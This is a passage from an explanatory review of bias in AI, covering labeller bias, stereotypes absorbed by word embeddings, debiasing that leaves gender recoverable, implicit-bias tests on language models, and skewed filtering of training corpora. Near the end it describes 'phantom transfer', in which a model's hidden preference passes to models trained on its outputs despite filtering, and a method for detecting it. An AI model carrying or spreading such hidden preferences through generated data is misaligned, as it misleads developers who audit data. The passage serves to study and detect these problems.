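That assumption is unnecessary if even a small sample has trusted labels. Lending to 60 women who had been refused loans was one way to get such labels. For judgements such as whether a post is bullying, Bakalar and colleagues have an expert in the written policy relabel some of the posts that ordinary labellers have judged.

Comparing the labellers' error rates for each group can mislead, as it did with the clinic's disease tests, because the rates also depend on how many cases are easy. Here, those are posts as harmless as "Happy birthday!". Bakalar and colleagues instead use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as reading radar screens. It assumes that each post gives the labeller an impression of a certain strength, and that the labeller reports it if the impression exceeds a threshold t. Impressions follow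 one bell curve for harmless posts and another, with the same spread, for bullying. The distance d′ between the curves measures how well the labeller can tell the two apart. Both values follow from the error rates:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If φ is the share of a group's posts that are bullying, then a post exactly at the labeller's threshold has this probability of being bullying:

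implied threshold = 1 / [1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(−t × d′ + d′²/2)]

In an invented example, labellers wrongly report 10% of harmless posts and miss 20% of bullying posts in each of two groups. This gives t = 1.28 and d′ = 2.12 for both groups. But 20% of group A's posts are bullying, compared with 5% of group B's. The implied threshold is therefore 0.29 for A and 0.08 for B, so the labellers report B's posts at a much lower probability of bullying, even though their error rates are the same for both groups.

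Whether that is label bias depends on whether mistakes do equal harm in both groups, which Bakalar and colleagues leave to the people who set the policy. The method also assumes the bell curves, an assumption that fails if there are three types of post, such as obviously harmless, obviously bullying and ambiguous. A low d′ for one group is hard to interpret, because its posts may be difficult to judge or labellers may take less care over them. The method needs group membership and expert labels but no probe model.

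### When annotators share a bias

An expert or AI system that checks the labellers' work can share their prejudice. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) study how useful repeated checks are when human and AI annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Their main example is choosing the better of two answers, where annotators may all favour the longer one.

Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. A reviewer approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, so each approval triples the odds. After three independent approvals, the odds are 4 × 3³ = 108 to 1, and the label seems 99% certain to be right. But if a shared bias makes reviewers approve 90% of wrong labels too, right and wrong labels are equally likely to be approved, so the chance stays at 80% however many reviewers approve. If the bias affects only half of the wrong labels, no number of approvals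 can raise the chance above 89%.

Yang and colleagues prove that treating approvals as independent can make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method tracks two explanations for agreement, correctness and bias, and chooses whether to accept the label, pay for another review, ask for a fresh label or send the case to an arbitrator. A fresh label can help where another review can't, if annotators who start from scratch respond differently when the original label is wrong. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims, the method made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than a version that tracked correctness and bias separately.

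That saving is modest, and the method requires estimates of how often reviewers approve right and wrong labels with and without the bias. These would probably have to come from cases with trusted labels. But the argument about agreement doesn't depend on the method, and it also applies to annotators who all read one group's posts as more aggressive. If the expert does too, comparing the annotators with the expert can miss the bias, just as checking dating profiles against a survey can miss exaggeration if people also exaggerate in the survey. Loan repayments avoid this problem because they don't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

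## How word representations absorb patterns from society

A model learns social patterns from ordinary text through the words that people write near one another. This is easiest to follow in word embeddings, the standard way of representing words in the mid-2010s, before large language models replaced them for most uses.

### From counts to vectors

The program starts by counting how often each word appears within a few places of every other word. This invented table gives the counts for four words and four neighbours:

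| | Near "her" | Near "his" | Near "hospital" | Near "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 50 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| engineer | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| she | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| he | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |

Raw counts favour common words, which appear often near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

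PMI(word, neighbour) = log₂ [P(word, neighbour) / (P(word) × P(neighbour))]

Every row and column here adds up to 200, and the whole table to 800, so chance predicts 200 × 200/800 = 50 in each cell. The PMI of "nurse" and "hospital" is log₂(100/50) = 1. A count of 50 gives 0, and a count of 25 gives −1. Each row then becomes a vector:

nurse = (0, −1, 1, −1)

engineer = (−1, 0, −1, 1)

she = (1, −1, 0, −1)

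he = (−1, 1, −1, 0)

"Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.67 to "she" and −0.67 to "he", and the figures are reversed for "engineer". The table doesn't record how often "nurse" appears beside "she". The two words are close because they have similar neighbours, and half of their similarity comes from the column for "bridge", a word unrelated to gender that rarely appears near either.

A real table is far too big to use directly. The makers of the Google News embedding gave vectors to 3 million words and phrases, so a full table of pairs would have 9 trillion cells. Embedding programs compress this information into a few hundred numbers per word, which gives words with similar rows similar vectors. Some programs never build the table at all. In skip-gram with negative sampling, a common version of the program word2vec, the computer reads through the text and adjusts the vectors until they are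 good at distinguishing a word's real neighbours from words picked at random. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that this amounts to compressing a table of PMI scores. Each word has one vector as a word and another as a neighbour, and multiplying them together gives approximately

word's vector · neighbour's vector ≈ PMI(word, neighbour) − a constant

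No step in this procedure treats the link between "nurse" and "she" differently from the link between "nurse" and "hospital".

### The gender direction and the analogies

Subtracting "he" from "she" in the example gives (2, −2, 1, −1), a direction that runs from male to female. Multiplying it by the vector for "nurse" gives 4, and by the vector for "engineer" −4, so the sign shows whether a word lies towards "she" or "he". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues did this with the Google News vectors in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. A single pair can mislead because its words may have other uses, as "man" does in "oh man!", so the researchers combined ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", into one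 gender direction.

American crowd workers also rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the she–he axis. The positions in a second embedding, trained on web pages with a different program, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those in the first, so the skew wasn't limited to news or to one program.

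In the most famous result, the vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker". To collect analogies more systematically, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 word pairs that differed in the same way as "she" and "he". For 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", at least half of the ten raters judged the analogy appropriate, and for 29, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", at least half judged it stereotyped.

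The usual way to solve "a is to b as c is to d" is to pick the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code never returns one of the three input words. For "he is to engineer as she is to x" in the four-word example, that leaves "nurse" as the only possible answer, whatever the counts. They removed the restriction and repeated some well-known queries on the Google News vectors:

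| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : x | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : x | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : x | homemaker | computer programmer |

The last column doesn't prove that the vectors are neutral, because the unrestricted search tends to return an input word whether or not there is bias. Without the restriction, accuracy on a standard set of ordinary analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the search gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". The restricted search, however, can't return an input word such as "doctor" even if the vectors treat men and women exactly alike, so "nurse" is poor evidence of prejudice.

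Researchers' choices can distort the results further. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round, so they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through the top answers and picked one that fitted the stereotype. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases but consider analogies a bad way to measure them. The positions of occupations on the she–he axis, and the association tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran, don't depend on analogy searches.

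### How much of the skew is fact

An occupation's vector may lie closer to "she" because more women do the job, because people think of it as women's work, or both. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared embeddings with American census data. For each occupation, they measured how much closer its vector was to words for women than to words for men. They used surnames to make the same comparison for ethnic groups. They reported r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

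| Embedding and comparison | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, women's share of each occupation in 2015 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Google News, the same for professional occupations only | 0.595 | 0.77 |
| Historical texts, women's share, each decade from 1910 to 1990 | at least 0.123 | at least 0.35 |
| Google News, Hispanic share in 2010 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Google News, Asian share in 2010 | 0.065 | 0.25 |

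These correlations are lower than the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found for 50 occupations. Women's share of each occupation accounts for about half of the variation in the Google News vectors, and much less in the historical vectors for some decades. Still, occupations in the historical vectors moved closer on average to words for women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered them.

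Some of the remaining variation is noise, and some may arise because the news articles are older than the 2015 figures. But much of it matches popular stereotypes. For the occupations that the crowd workers had rated, their ratings predicted the vectors better (r² = 0.655) than women's share of the jobs did (0.452). Garg and colleagues then calculated how far each occupation's vector and stereotype rating were from what its share of women would predict, and found that the two differences had a correlation of 0.81. If an occupation's vector was more female than its share of women would predict, its stereotype rating usually was too.

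Unlike a correlation, a regression can detect a shift that affects every occupation equally, because it estimates the skew for a job with as many women as men. That estimate was close to zero in the Google News vectors. In the vectors from historical texts, such jobs lay closer to words for men in every decade, so those vectors overstated how male the workforce was.

Text can also differ from the world when its writers aren't prejudiced, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often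 as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

They attribute this to writers' goals. Writers want to be informative, so they mention a pencil's color if it is blue but seldom if it is yellow. They also focus on what readers care about, which is why reporters covering a forest fire count the houses lost but not the chipmunks killed. What writers consider worth mentioning also depends on the kind of text, so a sports page and a financial newspaper distort the world differently.

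Reporting bias can even reverse a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unexpected. Counting only these phrases would suggest that most nurses are men. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to words for women, because it depends on all the words that appear near "nurse", not just "male" and "female". Pronouns probably contribute to this, since a writer who mentions a nurse a second time will often use "she" or "he", even if the nurse's sex is unremarkable.

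The frequencies in text are a distorted record of the world, and embeddings don't simply copy them. A good match between embeddings and job statistics is evidence about those jobs, but not about associations that nobody has checked, such as those between surnames and crime.

### Why removing the gender direction leaves the old groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed to correct the vectors by removing the gender direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition. With g as the gender direction (scaled to length 1) and w as the vector of a word such as "nurse", the correction is

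new w = w − (w · g) g

followed by rescaling the result to length 1. In the four-word example, using "she" minus "he" as the direction, "nurse" then has a similarity of exactly zero to both "she" and "he". A second step makes neutral words equally close to both members of other pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

The correction works perfectly by that standard, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the vectors still contained much of the old pattern in another form. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' former gender in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the correction and 50% for random guessing. They also trained a classifier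 on 1,000 words to predict which way each had leaned. It was right for 88.9% of 4,000 other words, compared with 98.3% with the original vectors. For a rival method, which confined gender to a single coordinate during training so that users could discard it, the figures were 85.6% in the clustering test and 96.5% in the classifier test.

The gender direction is only a small part of each vector. Among 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the average similarity to it, ignoring the sign, was 0.08. Suppose two words have a much higher similarity of 0.30 to the gender direction, and 0.60 to each other. Removing the direction takes 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 off the product of their vectors, and rescaling recovers some of that:

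new similarity = (0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.56

The two words are almost as close as before. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it remains near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which all leaned towards "she" too. These neighbours act as proxies, like those in the loan file. A program that learned from past decisions to mark down "receptionist" on a résumé could also mark down "caregiver", without using any word for women.

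Many of these links also carry meaning. "Nurse" is near "caregiver" partly because women do most of both jobs and partly because both involve looking after people. Bolukbasi and colleagues make the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both associated with men but would be related anyway. Separating "nurse" from "caregiver" completely would remove some of what the words mean, so the objection that correction damages meaning is partly valid here.

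The 92.5% figure doesn't measure how much prejudice is left, though. The words that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose links with women are mostly factual, and a program could group those correctly even if the text contained no stereotypes. But Gonen and Goldberg show that gender can still be recovered from the corrected vectors, which is enough to make the correction an unreliable safeguard.

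### From word vectors to language models

The embeddings in these studies give each word one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a river bank or a savings bank. Newer language models compute a new vector each time a word appears, using the rest of the sentence. These contextual representations can distinguish a nurse called John from a nurse called Mary. But the models still learn from which words occur together, usually by predicting the next word.

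That training goal penalises a model for being more balanced than its text. Suppose that after "the nurse said that", the next word is "she" in 80% of cases and "he" in 20%. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. On average, it is

penalty = −0.8 × ln(probability of "she") − 0.2 × ln(probability of "he")

If a text uses "she" 80% of the time and another pronoun the rest, a model that gives each pronoun a 50% probability has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "she" 80% has an average penalty of 0.50, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the model towards the proportions in the text, whether they come from employment, stereotypes or reporting bias.

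*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) shows gendered associations in Apertus-8B-Base, a model that has only been pretrained. The prompt was "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". With names such as Lisa and Mary, likely continuations included "nurse" and "teacher", while names such as Robert and Charles led to "professional" and then to "soccer player" or "musician". The skew varied by occupation, with "doctor" going with male names 59.3% of the time and "lawyer" only 51.3%. These percentages come from one small model and a short list of names, so they matter less than the overall pattern.

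*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared models' biases with the PMI of stereotyped word pairs in their training text. Bias appeared early in training, while its association with these PMI scores was rising quickly. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, largely preserved that association. The paper suggests that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning to write fluently, since both depend on the same statistics. The timing fits this explanation, but changing the text and retraining the model would test it more directly.

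### Models that pass explicit tests

Post-training does change what models say when someone asks about groups directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions that don't contain enough information to answer. A biased model would fall back on a stereotype, but GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of them.

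The researchers then tested it indirectly, with a version of the Implicit Association Test that needs no access to a model's vectors. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two names or group words after each. For science and gender, the score is

score = share of "girl" words from the humanities + share of "boy" words from the sciences − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete split along stereotyped lines. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" with seven others, five of them sciences, so its score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

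Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The associations tended to be stronger in larger models. In the strongest racial result, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. This may partly reflect the words in the test, because the colours white and black have long stood for good and evil. The association was weaker when the prompts used African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

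The format also pushes models to choose, because the prompt doesn't offer "neither" as an answer. A second test was closer to ordinary use. In one task, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Most models tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Decisions were less skewed than word associations, and models refused about a fifth of the decision tasks but none of the word tasks.

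These models are old, and results from newer ones are mixed. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a similar word test to see whether models link Dutch street language with ethnic names. The average score was 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.80 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-30B showed hardly any association. Counting only the street words that a model could correctly paraphrase lowered the scores slightly. Some of this association may be accurate, since a multiethnolect is a way of speaking that develops among young people from several ethnic groups.

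*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports more encouraging results for some commercial models. It replaces the names of groups with characteristics that hint at them, again in questions without enough information to answer. All eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were more biased with hints than with explicit group names. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini had nearly the same bias scores in both cases, but the hints made all three more likely to guess when they should have declined to answer. Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.76, and the other two lost more. Still, the commercial models' guesses followed stereotypes less than those of the open-weight models.

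Whether a model reasons before it answers can matter as much as which model it is. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on the 15 stereotypes that had given consistent results before, with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
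| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large drops, the one in Claude is more informative because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off, while o3 and GPT-4.1 may differ in other ways too. Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking race with guilt, which is widely recognised as harmful, and almost no effect on skin tone, where the test words "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

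Apsel and Jones also tested words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near positive or negative words. For example, "cause" often precedes "damage" or "illness", while "restore" often precedes "peace" or "health". Reasoning did not similarly reduce these associations. The models that improved had probably learned to recognise a test of social stereotypes and answer it more evenly, while still relying on the statistics of neighbouring words elsewhere.

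## Measuring skew in text and image collections before training

Models learn associations from which words appear near one another, so a developer can look for skew before training by counting neighbouring words. The counts show which associations a model could learn, but not which are facts and which are stereotypes.

### Counting neighbours

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure a word's gender skew with PMI. They take the word's PMI with a list of female terms, such as "she" and "daughter", and subtract its PMI with a list of male terms, such as "he" and "son". The word's overall frequency cancels out, which leaves

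PMI bias = ln [P(word | female terms) / P(word | male terms)]

P(word | female terms) is the share of word positions near the listed female terms that the word fills. "Near" could mean within ten words, for example.

Suppose "nurse" fills 300 of 100,000 contexts of female terms and 100 of 200,000 contexts of male terms:

ratio = (300/100,000) / (100/200,000) = 0.003/0.0005 = 6

The PMI bias is ln 6 = 1.79. The raw counts alone would suggest a ratio of 3, because this text has twice as many contexts for men as for women. As long as the word fills only a small share of the contexts, the uncertainty is also easy to calculate:

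standard error ≈ √(1/300 + 1/100) = 0.115

95% interval for the ratio = e^(1.79 ± 1.96 × 0.115) = 4.8 to 7.5

In a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia, the ratio for "nurse" was 3.7. The confidence interval for this ratio is probably too narrow, because the formula treats every occurrence as independent, while one long biography of a nurse can contain dozens.

The interval is also calculated with the word lists taken as given. Valentini and colleagues ran a permutation test on an embedding measure, shuffling the 16 gender terms between the lists, and found a significant skew for only two occupations, whereas the intervals from direct counts showed one for most occupations. They attribute the difference to the weakness of permutation tests on short lists, which is fair, but the two methods also test different things. Shuffling tests whether the result depends on the particular gender terms, while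 an interval can be narrow even if a list is badly chosen.

### Direct counts and embeddings compared

Embedding measures depend on the neighbours that two words share. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, argue that these shared neighbours bring in irrelevant material. In their Wikipedia data, the words that pulled "CEO" towards men included "billionaire" and "banker", which have no gender. They therefore measured only the direct association between an occupation and the gender terms, and compared both methods with women's share of jobs in the United States. The table gives the correlations for two lists of occupations:

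| Source of the word statistics | Shared neighbours, 40 jobs | Direct association, 40 jobs | Shared neighbours, 96 jobs | Direct association, 96 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, with negative scores set to zero | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| word2vec | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GloVe | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

For word2vec and GloVe, they reconstructed the direct associations from the trained vectors, which smooths out some of the noise in raw counts. Direct association did better in five of the six comparisons, though several of the differences are small given how few occupations there were. Valentini and colleagues found almost no difference on a similar task, with a correlation of 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both embeddings. The PMI correlation rose to 0.79 when they gave less weight to uncertain counts.

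Job statistics are an imperfect check on a measure of gender skew in text. Rekabsaz and colleagues assume that this skew reflects gender skew in the labour market, but text also reflects stereotypes, as Garg and colleagues found. A measure that captured those stereotypes accurately might therefore match the job figures less well.

A shuffling experiment gives a better reason to prefer direct counts. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia. This destroys every association between words but keeps each word's frequency, so a sound measure should find no pattern. Yet in embeddings trained on the shuffled text, common words lay closer to the male terms, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words also lay closer to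 the female terms.

The probable cause is that vectors encode how common a word is, and "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia against 3.5 million for "she". A common occupation word could therefore look more male than a rare one even if writers used both in the same way. The PMI measure showed a slight male skew at every frequency but no such trend.

Direct counts are less reliable for rare words. Suppose "phlebotomist" appears three times near female terms and once near male terms, with the same totals as before. The ratio is again 6, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 58. If the word never appears near a male term, the ratio is infinite unless the analyst adds a small number to each count. Adding 0.01 to counts of three and zero gives a ratio of about 600, while adding 0.5 gives 14, so the analyst's choice largely determines the result. Embeddings work better for rare words because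 they also draw on similar words. A direct count misses synonyms unless someone adds them to the list.

### Tracing a score to particular documents

A single score for a collection gives no clue to which documents produced it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define a document's contribution as the difference it makes:

contribution = bias with the document − bias without it

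To avoid retraining the embedding for every document, they adapted influence functions, the method for tracing mistakes to training examples, to GloVe. The usual calculation would be far too slow because GloVe has hundreds of parameters for every word, so they held the neighbour vectors fixed so that each word's vector can be updated separately. The program then recalculates only the vectors of the WEAT words in each document.

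"Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings" predicts how removing articles from a collection would change the bias in word embeddings trained on it. In New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, the WEAT effect size linking men with science and women with the arts was 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles with the largest predicted contributions, 0.07% of the collection, reversed the association. Across all the paper's experiments, the predictions explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes after retraining. Removing the top 10,000 articles from the same ranking also cut the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11.

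Many of these articles were about the work of male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries and a report headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which listed almost only men. Such articles may be accurate, in which case deleting them lowers the score by removing true records of an unequal profession. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so counting the test words would have missed them.

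The reversal is also less impressive than it sounds. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and removing documents changes the vectors of rare words most. A developer could therefore get a good WEAT score by deleting a few articles while leaving most gendered associations in place. Brunet and colleagues confirmed the change with a second bias measure, but it used the same science and arts words.

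*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends the method to other networks, including word2vec, where the bias test is unrelated to the training task. Before the intended model exists, these methods can only examine a probe.

### Whose text the filters remove

Before training, developers usually filter out web pages that seem offensive, badly written or in the wrong language, which changes who appears in the data. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used collection of 365 million English web documents. One of its filters deleted every document that contained any word on a blocklist originally written to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

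Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates a text's dialect and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, science or law. In a hand-checked sample of removed documents that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

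However, the blocklist accounts for only a little of the shortage of African American English. Documents in that dialect make up 0.07% of the finished collection. Restoring the 42% that the blocklist removed would raise their share to only about 0.11%, so most of the shortage came from earlier filters, from what the crawler had found on the web, or from errors in the program used to identify dialects, which was trained on tweets.

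Newer audits show that different filters remove different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of web text and counted mentions of people whose sex and origin they could look up. The table gives three of the filters. The last column follows from their counts for all the people they identified:

| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
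|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

The word list removed mentions of Western women at almost twice the rate for Western men, but it removed so little that women's overall share barely changed. The two quality filters raised that share. Women made up only about a fifth of the mentions before any filtering, so auditing only the filters would miss most of the gap. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of the difference in removal rates comes from the filters removing what their designers intended.

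*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these percentages don't show what share of all writing about women or transgender people the list would remove. In a sample of 500 sentences, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented cases where automated systems disagreed, so this figure may not hold for flagged text in general.

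Quality and language filters also affect social groups unequally. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten such filters on 10.3 million websites that have a page where the owners describe themselves. One set of rules, based on features such as document length and repeated text, removed 47% of pages from sites about fashion and women but 19% from legal sites. Many of the fashion pages listed products and probably relied on pictures, so they may really have contained little useful prose. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for northern Europe to 31% for eastern Asia. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

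### Word lists, languages and guessed identities

All these figures depend on deciding which text belongs to which group. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to identify a document's author, so they measured dialect, which misses the many Black Americans who write in standard English. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because few website owners state them. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked people up in Wikidata, a public database that covers more men than women and more Westerners than others. Their audit therefore describes well-known people, and the database may partly explain the low share of women.

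Lists of gender terms are simpler, but the usual ones cover only men and women. They also work poorly in some languages. In Spanish, "enfermera" means a female nurse and "enfermero" a male one, so a skew in either word would mostly reflect grammar. Nearly all the studies described here used English text, for which language tools work best.

Training collections now run to trillions of words or word pieces, so auditors usually work with samples, which can contain too few examples of rare kinds of text. A sample of 100,000 documents is large enough to compare "he" with "she", but if 0.07% of documents are in African American English, it would contain only about 70 of them.

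### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

One way to test image collections for bias is to train a classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from, which requires no word lists or guesses about identity. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, this should be nearly impossible. In 2011, Torralba and Efros tried it with 12 datasets, and their classifier did significantly better than chance, which they took as evidence of bias. In 2024, Liu and He repeated the test with a modern network on three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

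Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, find that result odd because twenty people who tried the task averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. If the task required understanding what the pictures show, people should have done better than such a small network.

The researchers suspected that the networks were using image size. The three collections differ in typical resolution, and resizing every picture to the same dimensions leaves faint traces of the original size. To test this, they generated textures with no recognisable content. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, three trained networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

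Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a vision model that gives similar vectors to pictures of similar things, and grouped the vectors into three clusters without using the dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets in 47% of cases. To check whether resolution affected the clustering, they mixed DataComp pictures with artificially sharpened copies. A classifier could tell the two apart 95% of the time, but clustering did no better than chance, so the clustering was largely insensitive to resolution. Among the correctly clustered pictures, CC had more people and indoor scenes, DataComp had more products, and YFCC had more landscapes and streets.

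The textures are strong evidence that the older test exaggerates differences in content, but clustering may understate them. The program groups pictures by whatever varies most, such as indoor or outdoor setting, and could miss a smaller difference, such as one collection showing far fewer women at work. Varying the number of clusters from two to ten made little difference, but clustering could still have missed differences of this kind. The true figure for how separable the collections are by content is probably between the 47% from clustering and the 85% from classification.

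Both versions also compare datasets only with one another. If all three collections showed women as nurses and men as engineers at the same rates, neither test would detect the skew. Detecting a shared skew requires reference data, such as the labour statistics that Guilbeault and colleagues compared with Google images.

### Bias that no single example shows

Language models now write some of the data used to train other models, and this data can carry a bias that is not visible in any single example. A model with a hidden preference for some topic can pass that preference to models trained on its answers about other things, even after a filter has removed every explicit mention of the topic.

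Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for such preferences in whole datasets. They turned each answer into a vector and subtracted the vector of an unbiased model's answer to the same question. The difference between any two paired answers is mostly noise, but averaging the differences over the dataset largely cancels the noise and leaves a consistent shift in wording. They searched a large vocabulary for the 20 terms closest to that average. For a dataset with a hidden preference for Catholicism, the closest terms included "spirituality", "compassion" and "morals".

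Their best method scored 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, when they had an unbiased version of the model that wrote the data. It found a related term for 97% of the hidden biases and falsely reported 7% of the biases that a dataset didn't have. When they had to use other models for comparison, the best score was 0.46, because differences in writing style obscured the signal. Developers who buy or download data will often have to use other models too.

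The experiment was also easier than a real audit, since a biased model had written every answer and each dataset had only one bias. The method often finds the general subject, such as religion, but misses the exact target. It can't determine whether the data favours or opposes the target, so a dataset that praised Catholicism and one that attacked it might give the same result.

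## Whether bias measured in data predicts bias in the model

A skew in the data matters most if it predicts how the finished model will behave. If it doesn't, the developer might as well skip checking the data and test the model's decisions. Researchers have studied the link by damaging data on purpose and by comparing finished models with the data they learned from. The link is strong for wrong labels in tabular data and for gender skew in images, but much less reliable for language.

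### Adding known errors to tables

Ceccon and colleagues, who designed the Data Bias Profile, also trained models on their damaged datasets and measured the gap in true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with a favourable label who also get a favourable prediction:

gap = P(favourable prediction | favourable label, advantaged group) − P(favourable prediction | favourable label, disadvantaged group)

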